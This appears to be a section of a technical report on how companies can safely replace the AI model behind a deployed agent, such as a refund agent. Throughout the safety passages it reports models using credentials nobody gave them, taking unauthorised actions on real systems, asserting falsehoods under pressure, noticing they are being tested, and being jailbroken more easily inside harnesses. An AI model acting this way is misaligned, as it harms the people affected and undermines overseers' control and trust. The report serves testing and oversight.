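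### Moving and repairing the memory

Excerpts have a different weakness, because searching them depends on an embedding model. This model turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search program looks for pieces whose embeddings are close to the question's. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, even if they are the same length. When Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model and converted all the excerpts, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. When they converted only half, it rose by 5.0 points, and no error message appeared. A company that replaces the embedding model along with the main one should build a complete new index before switching.

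Rewriting damaged notes without the original history never brought accuracy up to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the full history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each, but Llama never did because it ran out of output space every time. Keeping full histories also creates privacy risks, so Goyal and Ray recommend encryption, limited access and a schedule for deletion.

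Some newer systems store memory in a model's parameters instead of text, which ties the memory to that model. In *RPMem*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a shared memory format with a separate decoder for each model. The company can then keep the memory when it swaps models, but has to train a new decoder each time.

Goyal and Ray advise companies to treat a model upgrade as a memory migration and test it in the direction they plan to move. They also tried a quick check with 20 questions, but its estimate of accuracy on the remaining questions was off by about 10 points on average. That is accurate enough to identify a disastrous swap but not to approve one with a 3-point margin.

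For the refund agent, the paired comparison should use copies of the live notes and rules, and judge each model by the refunds it pays in the simulated payment system. The shop should then let the candidate model handle a few simulated weeks of returning customers without resetting the notes, and check whether it still pays the right refunds when it relies on notes it wrote itself.

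## Claude Mythos: large shifts in rare, serious behaviour between versions

When an agent's model is replaced, the agent keeps its notes, its rules and its credentials, the passwords and access keys that let it use other systems. Anthropic has tested what its models do when they come across credentials that nobody gave them. It put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November.

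Capability scores changed much less. In a test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3%. A company moving from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 would raise this score by about a tenth and see almost no change in the sandbox rate, while one moving there from Mythos 5 would see the sandbox rate fall by a factor of more than 12.

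Some other measures of capability changed more. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considers Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers, and a Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the new model only "moderately more capable". None of these results shows how often a model will use credentials it shouldn't.

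Overall safety scores didn't reveal the problem with Mythos 5 either. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model had a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The system card, the document of test results that Anthropic publishes with a model, also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on one benchmark of resistance to planted instructions.

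Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported an incident in its tests of Mythos 5. The institute had given the model a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. The setting was unusual, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the 39% as a quirk of one artificial test.

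The rate of destructive actions also fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations, according to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Some changes have been for the worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert something false.

### What a swap means for an agent with credentials

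The 39% is not a forecast for ordinary work, because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose. It measures how often the model uses an opening when there is one. The number of harmful episodes also depends on how often openings occur:

harmful episodes = episodes × share with an opening × share of openings used

Suppose a configuration error leaves a finance administrator's password readable in 1 of every 1,000 of the refund agent's episodes. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent could read the password in 10 episodes. If the models behaved as they did in Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 would use the password about four times a month, and Mythos 5.2 about once every three months.

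Moving from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 would therefore make this agent much safer. The opposite move is easy to overlook because it may happen as a rollback, for example if customers dislike the new model's replies. If the shop has meanwhile given the agent more permissions because Mythos 5.2 stayed within the ones it had, Mythos 5 would get more access than before. A company should therefore retest the old model before a rollback if anything else in the agent has changed.

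It is less clear whether a company can treat Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 as equivalent on this behaviour. If each rate came from 300 scenarios, the 90% interval for the ratio of Mythos 5.2's rate to Opus 5.5's would be about 0.4 to 2, so Mythos 5.2 might use outside credentials about twice as often. With 1,000 scenarios each, the interval would be about 0.6 to 1.4, which is below the limit of 1.5 from the earlier example.

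Testing takes far fewer episodes if the shop creates the opening on purpose. With about 25 scenarios per model, it would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between rates of 39% and 3.1%. If it instead waited for openings that occur in 1 of 1,000 ordinary episodes, it would need about 30,000 episodes per model.

Anthropic's safeguards can also cause a model swap in the middle of an episode. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec reports that when these safeguards block a request, Anthropic returns a response from Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, so an upgrade also changes how often the older models are used. A company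 whose agent does security work needs to test this mixture of models.

### The harness changes safety scores too

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much safety scores change when the harness changes but the model doesn't. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. They answered both directly and inside three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Gringras set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in advance.

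Two of the harnesses passed when scores were averaged over models and benchmarks. One makes the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other uses several agents. Each lowered the score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. The third, map-reduce, splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points (6.4 to 8.1) and clearly failed.

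The measurement probably caused part of this failure. The map-reduce harness dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the parts it handed out, and Gringras found that changing the question format alone can move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that the models became less safe, though it does give good reason to think that a score from one harness may not hold in another.

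The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If two models scored the same outside the harness and reacted in these ways, they would score 35.6 points apart inside it. Gringras concludes that each combination of model and harness needs its own test, and that a single overall safety score is too unreliable to base a deployment decision on. Gringras built much of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, and asks for an independent replication.

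The differences can be even larger when a user tries to get round a model's refusals. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, with and without each of five harnesses for scientific work. In one condition, an automated attacker kept rewording the requests in response to the model's answers. Without a harness, the attack succeeded on 2% of requests with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Inside a harness called CACTUS, it succeeded on 60% with GPT-5.5 and 24% with GPT-6-Luna, a difference that a company comparing only the bare models would have missed.

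The effect depended on the harness as well as the model. With plain requests and no attacker, the DrugAgent harness raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 72% but left GPT-6-Luna's unchanged. The STELLA harness didn't raise the rate for any of the four models. The researchers ran the rewording attack only once and used GPT-5.5 to judge all the answers, including its own, so the exact figures are uncertain. They recommend repeating safety tests on the whole agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or control software changes.

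*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) offers an explanation for such gaps. A typical safety question describes a dilemma in a few sentences and lists the possible actions. An agent may have to find the same dilemma among hundreds of messages and files, and can respond in ways the question doesn't list. It also sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their arguments and evidence are preliminary, but both experiments are consistent with their explanation.

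### Which behaviours need tight limits

A proposed test for an agent's behaviours, similar to the FDA's classification of drugs, could use four criteria. Parts of the proposal have parallels in existing documents.

- Severity is how much harm a single failure can do.
- Irreversibility is whether anyone can undo that harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.
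- Downstream detection is whether a person or program reliably catches the failure before it does harm.
- Exposure is how often the agent gets the chance to fail, and how much it can reach when it does. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes a similar point, that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes.

A behaviour needs a tight limit if one failure can be severe or irreversible and no reliable check would catch it. How tight the limit should be depends partly on how many chances the agent has to fail. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around permissions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). At that rate, a refund agent that needed 20 outputs per episode could work around permissions up to 20 times a month.

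The table applies the criteria to six behaviours of the refund agent.

| Behaviour | Example of a failure | Can the shop undo it? | What might catch it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond permission | Using an administrator's password to pay more than $200 | Sometimes | Access controls, if nobody misconfigured them |
| Taking irreversible actions | Sending money to a stranger | Rarely | A payment system that pays only the original card |
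| Reporting on its own work | Telling a customer that a failed refund went through | Usually, once someone notices | Comparing the message with the tool log |
| Handing over to a person | Deciding a suspected fraud case alone | Depends on the decision | Very little, since staff never see the case |
| Handling private data | Sending one customer's address to another | No | A filter on outgoing messages, for some kinds of data |
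| Reading documents | Obeying an instruction hidden in a forged receipt | Depends on the instruction | Payment limits, if it concerns money |

False reports need a strict limit, even though the shop can still pay the customer later, because staff use the agent's reports to find its other failures. If the agent reports that it checked a receipt when it didn't, nobody will check it. The shop could relax this limit if a program compared every report with the tool log.

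Tone, length and the agent's choice of steps usually need only loose limits. It rarely matters whether the agent looks up the customer's order before or after it reads the refund policy, or whether its reply has 80 words or 120. But the criteria still apply to exceptions, such as skipping an identity check or GPT-4o's shift in tone, which included encouraging users to act on impulse. A company should therefore classify each behaviour by the consequences it can have in the company's own agent.

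### One-sided and two-sided limits

The shop needs only an upper limit on privacy breaches, payments to strangers, false reports and cases of obeying hidden instructions, because it has no reason to set a minimum for any of them. It can use a non-inferiority test or, for very rare failures, an absolute ceiling.

A candidate can meet all these upper limits by doing very little, so the shop also needs a lower limit on useful work, such as the share of customers who get the order details they are entitled to. For actions that are irreversible but often correct, such as paying refunds, it needs an upper and a lower limit on the total, and a tight upper limit on the wrong ones.

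Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows why one refusal rate is not enough, since it can combine an improvement with a decline. When tested as an agent, the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Its overall results on standard safety tests were broadly comparable to those of its predecessor, Opus 5, but in longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

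Handing over to a person also needs a two-sided limit, but the overall rate can stay the same while the agent hands over different cases. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests need a person, and both models hand over 1,000:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a person, handed over | 475 | 400 |
| Needed a person, not handed over | 25 | 100 |
| Didn't need a person, handed over | 525 | 600 |

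The candidate would pass an equivalence test on the handover rate even though it misses four times as many of the cases that need a handover. The shop should set a tight limit on missed cases and a looser one on unnecessary handovers. It needs people to label each test case as needing a handover or not, and a sample with enough cases of each kind.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model may notice that it is being tested and act differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

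In the worst case, this removes most of the value of a clean test. If the shop runs 3,000 episodes without a harmful one, and the model suspects a test in 96% of them, only 120 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the harm rate when it suspects nothing is then 2.5%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 episodes would support.

The same calculation weakens the comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios and used outside credentials as often as Mythos 5 in the rest, those remaining scenarios would add only 1.6 points to its rate (4% × 39%), which is consistent with the measured 3.1%. But this is an extreme case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would anywhere else. The 96% also comes from UK AISI's tests, and an ordinary refund request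 may raise much less suspicion.

A model can also become more reckless when it suspects that its surroundings are simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. InfoQ (2026) reports that in one case Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing a software package would be improper. It dismissed the risk after wrongly concluding that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the computer's date was in 2026.

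A test score may therefore be too good or too bad. Testing the incumbent and the candidate on the same cases doesn't remove the error, because one may suspect a test more often or react differently to the suspicion. A company can compare episodes in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but the model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Replayed work and monitoring in use

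One way to answer the objection is to make tests more like real work. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another unofficial summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic gave the model working computer tools and copies of its internal code. The company also started some tests from records of real user sessions, including ones in which a model had behaved worryingly.

The refund shop can replay its own logged requests against copies of its order and payment systems. It should keep dates, account records and error messages consistent, since small oddities may suggest a simulation. Replays become less realistic once the candidate does something the incumbent didn't, because the simulator then has to generate what happens next. Real logs also contain few opportunities for serious harm, so the shop has to add some, which makes the test somewhat less realistic.

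Another reply is to monitor the agent on real cases after the swap. UK AISI's primer lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things a monitor can detect. Companies often use a second AI model as the monitor, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

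Searching records afterwards can also take a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access, so it didn't find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August at the earliest. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other case as serious.

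The monitor has to intervene before an irreversible action takes effect. In the refund agent, a payment system that sends refunds only to the original card prevents the harm directly. Unlike a test score, that protection doesn't depend on whether the model identifies the customer as real or simulated.

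## Statistical gates for accepting a new model

The refund shop needs a rule for deciding, from its test results, whether to swap models or keep the incumbent. A rule based on the overall average could accept a candidate that improves on English requests but gets worse on Spanish ones. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) proposes a fixed release rule, or gate, that tests each slice of the workload separately.

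### The slice-wise gate

The gate has five steps:

1. Keep the incumbent available, and fix the slices, the score, a margin for each slice and the accepted error rate, usually 5%.
2. Search for a good candidate on development data, then freeze it.
3. Run the incumbent and the frozen candidate on the same fresh cases in every slice.
4. Run a non-inferiority test in each slice. Release the candidate only if it passes all of them, and otherwise keep the incumbent.
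5. Record the result. If the candidate failed, test any repaired version on new cases.

Step 4 differs by a single sign from a rule that many teams use, which is to release a candidate unless the tests detect harm. If d is the measured difference between the candidate and the incumbent, and SE its standard error, the two rules are:

No harm detected: d + 1.645 × SE ≥ −margin

Non-inferior: d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −margin

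A noisier test has a larger standard error, which makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a candidate that is truly 20 points worse, with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10 points. It passes the first rule 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

If a candidate is worse than the margin allows on any slice, the gate releases it at most 5% of the time. The share of released models that are harmful can be much higher. Suppose a company tests 100 candidates, of which 90 are just over the limit and 10 are good, and the good ones pass half the time. On average, about 4.5 harmful candidates and 5 good ones pass, so nearly half of the released models are harmful. A company should therefore be selective about which candidates it sends to the gate.

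The guarantee also depends on the fallback. Keeping the incumbent is always acceptable by this standard, because it cannot be worse than itself. A company that stores the model's weights can do this, but the shop rents its model, and the provider may change or retire it. If the candidate fails two weeks before the incumbent's shutdown, the shop needs another fallback, such as sending every refund to a person until a candidate passes.

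### One error rate for all the slices

The gate tests every slice at the full 5% significance level instead of dividing the 5% among the slices, because a candidate has to pass all the tests. Suppose a candidate is worse on Spanish requests by more than the gate allows. The shop can release it only if it passes the Spanish test, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. The other tests can't raise that chance, however many there are and however their results are related. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

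Zhang and colleagues tested the gate in a simulation with 32 slices and a margin of 2 points. One candidate was 2.2 points worse on one slice and 8 points better on the rest. With 512 cases per slice, the gate accepted this candidate in 2.6% of 20,000 trials. The rule that releases a model unless it detects harm accepted it in 99.7%, and a rule that only requires the measured loss to be within the margin accepted it in 41%.

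The first figure is so high partly because the candidate was only just over the limit. But it also rose with the number of slices, from 92.7% with a single slice. To avoid false alarms across 32 slices, the rule required stronger evidence of harm in each one, which made real harm harder to detect.

The gate often rejects good candidates. The table gives the results for a second candidate that was truly 1 point better on all 32 slices.

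| Cases per slice | Harmful candidate released | Good candidate released | Good candidate released if the 5% is divided by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 512 | 2.6% | 24% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 1.6% | 100% | 99.7% |

With 512 cases per slice, the good candidate failed three times out of four because it had to pass all 32 tests. It passed 96% of the time when the results in all the slices rose and fell together. The shop might get some of this benefit by translating the same requests into each language, though it would then learn less about what its Spanish customers actually write.

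### Many candidates need a correction

The argument for the slices doesn't apply to candidates, because a company usually needs only one candidate to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly over the limit. Each had less than a 4% chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials.

They describe three ways to prevent this. The company can divide the 5% by the number of candidates, which lowered the figure to 3.0%. It can fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. Or it can choose one candidate using development data and test only that one on the fresh cases, as in the five steps above.

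When the 5% is divided among more candidates, the number of cases needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. Verint compared ten candidate configurations with its incumbent on the same questions. A company doing the same would test each at 0.5%, and for an 80% chance of passing a good candidate on one slice, it would need about 1.9 times as many cases as for a single candidate. With 100 candidates, it would need about 2.8 times as many as for one. Prompt variants count as candidates too, so a team that tries 20 prompts with each of five models has 100.

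Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this kind of search produces false improvements on real data. The updates were mostly new thresholds and mixtures for small classifiers, with 173 options in the standard setup. When the same data were used to choose and judge the update, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on data held back from the start. False improvements were most common among small apparent gains, making up 38% to 64% of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to gain more than 2 points.

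Sunaryono's method suits a company with too few labelled cases to set some aside for testing. The company splits its cases into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. It resamples the results to estimate a range for the gain, and accepts an update only if the low end of that range is above half a point. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. But the company then chooses again using all the cases, so the version it deploys may differ from those it tested. Nobody has shown that the method works equally well for agents.

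### How many cases the gate needs

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases per slice that is enough for a good candidate to pass:

n = W² / (2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

W is the width of the range of possible score differences. It is 2 if each decision is right or wrong, because a case can change by anything from −1 to +1. γ is the distance between the candidate's true difference and the limit, α is the error rate, K is the number of slices, and β is the accepted chance that a good candidate fails. With 8 slices, a distance of 5 points and an 80% chance of passing, the calculation is:

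n = 800 × (1.73 + 1.92)² ≈ 10,700

The shop would need about 85,000 cases in all, more than eight months of requests. If the models are equally good and the margin is 3 points, the number of cases per slice rises to about 29,600. Increasing the number of slices from 8 to 32 has less effect, raising the number of cases per slice from 10,700 to 12,700.

These numbers are high because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores within the range and so has to allow for two models that disagree on every case. If the shop's models disagree on only 12% of requests, a standard approximate calculation gives about 620 cases per slice for a distance of 5 points and about 1,700 for 3 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that such approximations do not give a strict guarantee, and suggest exact tests or bounds that take the actual variation into account. The approximate test would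 probably be good enough for most of the shop's behaviours, but an absolute ceiling with an exact calculation is safer for payments to strangers.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten messages from one customer about one parcel are closer to one case than to ten.

The gate has so far never approved a real update. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits, with each digit as a slice, a margin of 3 points and 35 to 37 test images per slice. It kept the incumbent in all ten runs. In five of them, further training on all the digits had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, although the gate tested blends of the old and new networks, which had slightly smaller gains. With so few images, a candidate had to score about 38 points higher than the incumbent on every digit. Even a perfect candidate couldn't do that, because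 the incumbent was already right more than 90% of the time. The experiment shows that the fallback works, but a company with a test set this small would learn nothing about its candidate.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Much of the cost of a test comes from labels, which are people's judgements of whether each decision was right. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces this cost with a procedure called DISCERN. If two models make the same decision on a request, they are either both right or both wrong, so that request adds nothing to the difference between them. It follows that

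|Δ| ≤ ρ

where Δ is the difference in error rates and ρ is the share of requests on which the models disagree. Anyone can measure ρ without labels by running both models.

DISCERN first runs both models on live requests and estimates ρ. If the upper confidence limit for ρ is below the margin, the candidate passes without any labelling. Suppose the shop's two models make different decisions on 30 of 2,000 requests. The upper limit for ρ is about 2%, so the candidate cannot be more than about 2 points worse, which is within the shop's margin of 3 points.

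If the models disagree more often, people label a random sample of the disagreements. In the shop's earlier comparison, the models disagreed on 12% of requests. At that rate, an ordinary non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin would need about 820 requests, but staff would have to judge only the roughly 100 disagreements.

DISCERN needs more data than this because it lets a team check the results at any time and stop once they are clear. With an ordinary 5% test, the false-positive rate can exceed 5% if the team checks every day and stops at the first good result. DISCERN avoids this by using confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to hold at every check at once.

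Balachandran tested the procedure on 715 pairs of old and updated classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a 1-point margin, 56% of audits of harmless classifier updates needed no labels. When the models disagreed on more than 1% of cases, auditing a harmless update took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case. DISCERN also detected 98.6% of the updates that made a classifier at least 2 points worse, and flagged no harmless updates.

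The results show that compressing a model can change its behaviour substantially, depending on the method. Storing the weights less precisely changed almost no decisions, but halving the rank of the weight matrices changed 15% of decisions and lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

DISCERN needs fewer labels but more traffic. With a 1-point margin, its label counts imply that both models had to process at least 20,000 cases before a harmless update passed, which would take the shop two months. Staff must also choose which disagreements to label without regard to how they turned out. If they label a refund because the customer complained, the sample contains too many bad outcomes and the guarantee no longer holds. The score must also depend only on the decision, so that matching decisions always get matching scores. Balachandran therefore excludes free text that a person or another model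 has to judge.

### When two agents agree

The last condition is a serious problem for agents. Two models almost never write the same message, and they often look things up in a different order. If any difference in an episode counts as disagreement, ρ is close to 100% and the bound is useless. Even if two models had an independent 99% chance of choosing the same action at each step, they would differ at least once in 18% of 20-step episodes.

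The shop therefore has to decide which differences count. Balachandran does not cover agents, so the levels in this table are a proposal.

| What has to match | What a match establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every word and tool call | The episodes are the same | It almost never happens |
| Every tool call, in order | The agents read the same data and took the same actions | A harmless change of order counts as disagreement |
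| Every call that changes something, with its details | They made the same payments, handovers and notes | They may have read different data |
| The accounts at the end | The money ended up in the same place | One agent may have made a wrong payment and reversed it |

The right level depends on the harm being measured, because two episodes that match at that level must be equally good or bad by that measure. For wrong refunds, the third level is enough, because two agents that pay the same amount to the same card are both right or both wrong. It isn't enough for privacy, since one of them may have put another customer's address in its reply. The last three levels all leave out the text of replies, so the shop has to test for such leaks directly.

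The shop can also compare the models on one detail at a time, such as who gets paid. The two models may disagree about whether to pay on 12% of requests but pay different recipients on only 0.2%. Switching models can't raise the rate of payments to strangers by more than the share of episodes in which one model pays someone the other doesn't. That share includes episodes in which only one model pays, so the shop should count those too, unless staff confirm that the recipient was correct. Staff would then have few cases left to examine.

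Random variation between runs sets a minimum for ρ. Two runs of Moonshot's official K2 service disagreed about whether to call a tool on about 10% of requests, so even K2 could not be certified as its own replacement without labels. The shop should measure how often two runs of the incumbent disagree before deciding whether a label-free certificate is realistic.

The candidate also has to work on copies of the shop's systems, and an episode becomes less realistic once the candidate does something the incumbent didn't. The shop could count such episodes as disagreements and have staff judge them.

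### Negative flips

A candidate can pass every slice and still fail customers whom the incumbent served well. In the first comparison of the shop's two models, the incumbent was right on 90 of 100 requests, and the candidate got eight of those 90 wrong. If the candidate had also corrected eight of the incumbent's mistakes, the two models' averages would have been identical. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate does not limit these new errors, known as negative flips.

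*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the incumbent's correct cases that the candidate gets wrong. For the shop, this is 8 of 90, or 8.9%. Other researchers divide by all cases, which gives 8%. The two rates can differ much more when the incumbent is often wrong.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) counted negative flips in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They asked models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and kept the prompt the same for each new version. A flip means that the old version gave exactly the same grade as a human assessor and the new one did not. These are results for one of their two prompts:

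| Change of version | Correct grades, old → new | Flips, share of all pairs | Flips, share of the old version's correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 → 3.8 Flash | 45–52% → 47–51% | 2.3% | About 5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 23–24% → 36–41% | 6.7% | About 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 58–59% → 43–49% | 22.6% | About 38% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | 56–60% → 36–39% | 28.0% | About 48% |

Yu and colleagues describe 28.0% as the share of GPT-4o mini's correct grades that GPT-5 mini lost. That figure must be a share of all pairs, because losing 28.0% of the correct grades would not account for the drop in accuracy of more than 20 points that they report. The last column gives the loss as a share of GPT-4o mini's correct grades, which is almost half.

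Llama 3.1 is the more interesting case for a company planning a swap because it was much better overall but still got more than a quarter of its predecessor's correct answers wrong. Going back to Llama 3 would have been worse, losing the right grade on 21.8% of all pairs. A rollback can therefore surprise customers as much as the original swap, especially those used to the new model.

The flip rates also depend on the prompt. With a longer, rubric-based prompt, the rate for replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, while the rate for replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8% to 11.5%. The shop therefore can't assume that a published flip rate for a pair of models applies to its own agent.

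These rates probably overstate how often a refund decision would flip, because a grade that moves from 3 to 2 counts as a flip even if it makes little practical difference. Some flips may also be due to chance, and this uncertainty matters most for the 2.3% rate. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but this doesn't show how many individual grades changed.

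### Predicting which cases will flip

If a company could tell which requests were likely to flip, it could send them to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips across six updates of open-weight models and six sets of questions. They tested signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and how much less probability it assigned to the old model's answer. No signal worked reliably across tasks and updates, and combining several rarely helped.

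Some signals performed worse under realistic conditions. On multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82–85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when a new request arrives, a company doesn't know whether the old model would have answered it correctly. On all the questions, the figure fell to 59–63%.

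Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some flips, but it also discards answers that the new model had improved. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so larger models might be more predictable. But most of the signals require a model's internal probabilities, which a company that rents its model often can't get. For now, the shop should assume it can't predict which customers a swap will affect. It can still find the flips in its test set, have staff read them, and set a limit on the harmful ones.

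### Individual bioequivalence

Drug researchers had a similar concern about individual patients. According to the review *Bioequivalence*, the statisticians Sharon Anderson and Walter Hauck asked in 1990 whether products that match on average also match in each patient. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* explains the two situations they distinguished. A patient who has never taken the drug can start on any approved product, but a patient already taking one product needs a replacement that is switchable, meaning that it has the same effect in that patient.

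Average bioequivalence can't establish this, because rises in some patients can cancel out falls in others. An FDA working group discussed this variation in *Subject-by-formulation interaction in bioequivalence* (2000). Individual bioequivalence added it to the usual comparison of averages, together with the difference in consistency:

((μT − μR)² + σD² + σT² − σR²) / σR² ≤ 2.49

The new term, σD, measures how much the difference between the products varies from person to person. The other symbols mean the same as in the FDA's tests for narrow therapeutic index drugs. To estimate σD fully, researchers need repeat doses of both products, but each volunteer needs to repeat only one.

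The FDA published three guidance documents on individual bioequivalence from 1997 onwards. According to *Individual bioequivalence revisited* (2001), the final versions kept average bioequivalence as the main criterion and allowed individual bioequivalence in certain circumstances. The FDA dropped the individual criterion from its next guidance, in 2003. Its announcement of its May 2026 statistical guidance mentions population bioequivalence, a related criterion for some laboratory tests, but not individual bioequivalence.

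The main reason was a lack of evidence that the problem existed. *Bioequivalence* reports that a literature search in 2000 found essentially no cases in which products that were equivalent on average had failed in patients. Critics called the new criterion a theoretical solution to a theoretical problem. In *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence*, the drug industry's association considered the statistics reasonably sound but doubted that the criterion would make products switchable or that regulators needed it.

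*Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* cites a cyclosporine study in which the generic met the usual limits on average. In individual comparisons, total exposure was more than 20% below the brand's in 18% of cases, and peak level was more than 20% below in 38%. The 18% could be ordinary variation, because if a drug's level varies by 20% from one dose to the next, about 21% of people will show a drop that large between two doses of the same product. The 38% is harder to explain this way, unless peak levels vary much more or the generic's average peak was somewhat lower.

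The criterion also let a gain in one term offset a loss in another, a weakness that Liu and colleagues describe. Suppose the brand's σR² is 0.04, the generic's average level is 22% higher, and σD² is 0.07. If the generic is as consistent as the brand, it scores 2.75 and fails. If its within-person variance is half the brand's, it scores 2.25 and passes, even though its average level is still 22% higher and patients' responses to the switch differ just as much.

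### Repeating the same cases

The FDA's main reason for dropping the criterion does not apply to model swaps. Yu and colleagues found changed answers in every family of models they tested, even between neighbouring versions.

Repeated runs separate real flips from chance. Suppose the shop runs both models five times on each of 1,000 requests and counts the requests that the incumbent gets right all five times and the candidate gets wrong all five times. If both models had the same chance of being right on each request, this pattern would appear on average in at most 1 in 1,024 requests, or about one in the whole test. If the shop finds 12, most are real changes, and staff can read them all.

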